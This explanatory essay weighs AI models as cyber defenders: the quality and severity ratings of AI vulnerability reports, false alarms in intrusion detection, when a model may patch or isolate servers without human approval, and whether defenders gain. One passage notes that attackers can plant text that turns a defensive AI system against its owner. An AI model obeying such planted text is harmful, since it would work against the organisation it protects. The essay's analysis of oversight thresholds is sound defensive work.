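VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions the quality of the reports. The outside firms that check findings for Anthropic confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they reviewed. They count a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Maintainers have less reason to value such reports, so a model can evidently be right about the code and still waste their time. Curl's maintainers received 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.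 Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects may get better reports.

An AI system can also misjudge how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave to the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic gives priority to reporting flaws that look serious, so the reported flaws include many that Claude overrated and few that it underrated. But maintainers see only the flaws that Anthropic reports, and when about nine in ten are rated high or critical, the ratings give little help in deciding what to fix first.

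Companies that search their own code have had better results. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious, and judged that it had a lower rate of false reports than human testers. Businesses using another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic reported both results itself. It says patching was faster because these businesses employ people to fix the code and don't have to wait for volunteers, which is plausible.

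OpenAI tries to supply the missing reviewers through *Patch the Planet* (2026), part of its Daybreak programme for defenders, in which security engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it. The first trial covered 19 projects over five days. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it found hundreds of issues and produced dozens of patches that maintainers accepted. An accepted patch is better evidence of useful work than a reported flaw, because someone who knows the program has agreed to include it. But the trial occupied the whole research staff of Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner, so it would be hard to repeat for thousands of projects.

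The totals for OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code, are much larger. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, while an automatic check had judged over 500,000 fixed. The human-reviewed count is safer to rely on because many wrong patches passed the automatic checks in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

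### Few real alarms among many

Intrusion detection has a different difficulty, because almost everything that happens on a network is harmless. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed in 2000 why this makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of events that are malicious. Let *d* be the share of malicious events that trigger an alarm, and *f* the share of harmless events that do. The share of alarms that are real is

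*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 10 of a million events are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events raises about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Catching every malicious event would hardly change this share, so the detector needs a lower false-alarm rate to improve it much.

| Harmless events that trigger an alarm | False alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
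|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

Even the third row may not be good enough. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most people who supervise power stations and factories stop trusting a warning system when half its alarms are false. He had no such experiments from cybersecurity, so the false-alarm rate at which analysts stop paying attention is uncertain. Once they do, the detector's 99% makes little difference, because nobody acts on the alarms.

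A language model could help by reading the alarms and the records around them. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 99% of the real ones. Of the 1,010 alarms in the first row, about 10 real and 10 false ones would remain, so half would be real. The detector and the model, both fairly ordinary filters, would together match a single detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%.

Using a model to review a detector's alerts works only if the model can clear most of the harmless events that the detector flags, and it may not be able to. An administrator who logs in at three in the morning to repair a server looks suspicious to both unless the model can see the repair schedule. The model also reads text that intruders may have written. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, warns that attackers can use such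 text to turn a defensive system against its owner.

CSIS also finds that the strongest results for AI monitoring and repair still come from pilots and controlled settings. In one promising case, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This success shows that the model can notice fraud, but to judge its reliability, the bank would also need to count how many legitimate transfers the model held up and how many frauds it missed.

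### What a model may do without approval

An analyst can read a doubtful alarm with little effort, but disconnecting a server because of one is disruptive. If the detector in the first row of the table could disconnect machines by itself, it would do so wrongly about a hundred times for every intrusion it stopped. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm takes a lot of resources, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes rules that use waiting time to decide how to respond.

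The rule for the hospital's records system, which weighs expected harm against the cost of disconnecting, also applies here. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intrusion would cost a company $50,000. If disconnecting an office laptop costs $1,000, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion is above 2%. If disconnecting the main server costs $40,000, the chance has to be above 80%. The same alarm could therefore justify disconnecting the laptop but not the server.

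Drafting a patch is much less risky than isolating a server. A bad draft wastes a reviewer's time, but it can't affect customers until somebody releases it. A model can therefore reasonably write drafts overnight without asking anyone, as long as the reviewers can keep up. Isolating a server takes effect at once. Someone can reconnect it within minutes, but if it runs an online shop, the shop doesn't get back the orders it lost in the meantime.

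Letting a model isolate servers without approval saves time, which matters because an intruder may steal data while the person who has to approve each step is asleep. But even GPT-6.2 Astra needed more than five hours for its quickest takeover of the Zero Energy range, so the model would often have time to ask if the company has someone on call. A company with no one on call has a stronger reason to let the model act alone, particularly on machines the company can do without for a night.

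Current programmes mostly keep a person in charge of changes. When Anthropic scans code for vulnerabilities, a person must approve every patch before anyone applies it, according to TNW (2026). OpenAI likewise lets maintainers decide which patches to accept. These rules are sensible while so many patches are wrong, but they don't specify how reliable a model must be before it needs less supervision.

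A threshold for defensive use could state when a model needs less supervision, instead of when it needs more safeguards. The cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all describe attacks. None of them sets an error rate below which a model may release a patch or disconnect a server by itself.

Theori's system in the AI Cyber Challenge used something closer to a defensive threshold. It sometimes wrote a patch for a suspected flaw it had not been able to trigger. Before submitting one of these riskier patches, it waited at least 45 minutes and checked how well its earlier, better-supported patches had done. A company could likewise let a model make riskier repairs to its software only after the model's better-supported repairs had done well.

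A useful threshold would specify the task and the type of machine, and set separate limits for false alarms and misses. Testing it could take a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a model's false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, testers would need about 300,000 harmless events with no false alarms. A benchmark with a few hundred questions can't show this, however well the model scores. The events would also have to resemble those on the network the model will protect, since ordinary behaviour at a bank may look strange at a university.

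### Whether equal skill favours defenders

If attackers and defenders have equally good models, defenders may have an advantage because they control the code. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because fixing a flaw denies it to attackers forever. Defenders can also search a program for flaws before releasing it. Attackers who lose a flaw have to find another, which becomes harder as defenders remove the ones that are easy to find.

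The argument that AI helps defenders is strongest when a program's owner can both fix it and deliver the fix. Mozilla's 271 repairs in one version of Firefox are a good example, since browsers usually update themselves. Schneier expects new software to generally favour defenders. He is less confident about older software, because some of it has no maintainer and some can't be updated. He also doubts that models will learn to patch flaws as easily as they find them, because patching requires a broader understanding of the program.

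A patch protects only those who install it. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. An operator that installs patches once a quarter leaves a newly fixed flaw open for about 45 days on average, and attackers may have a working exploit for nearly all of that time.

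The fall is probably less steep than these figures suggest. If they group flaws by the date of disclosure, the latest averages can't yet include flaws that attackers will first use next year. The figures also cover only flaws that attackers have used, and most flaws are never used. VulnCheck found attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about the average flaw, but an operator who can install only a few updates doesn't know in advance which flaws attackers will use.

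Attackers and defenders with equal skill are also more likely to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. When independent searches overlap like this, fixing a flaw is more valuable and delaying the fix is more dangerous, because an attacker might soon find the same flaw. Thousands of reported flaws are still unpatched, so counting discoveries overstates how much defenders have gained so far.

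Finding more flaws would not have stopped the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks on British organisations, because the attackers used weaknesses that were already known. Installing patches faster might have stopped some of the attacks. In the survey of industrial operators that IAPS cites, 48% named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle to patching, and 47% named the risk of interrupting their operations. Schneier suggests that AI could test updates on a simulated copy of a system, which would address the risk of interruption.

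If a water company's pump controls can't be updated, Schneier's alternative is AI that inspects incoming traffic and blocks attacks before they reach the vulnerable software. The filter would need a very low false-alarm rate, because blocking a genuine command could stop the pumps.
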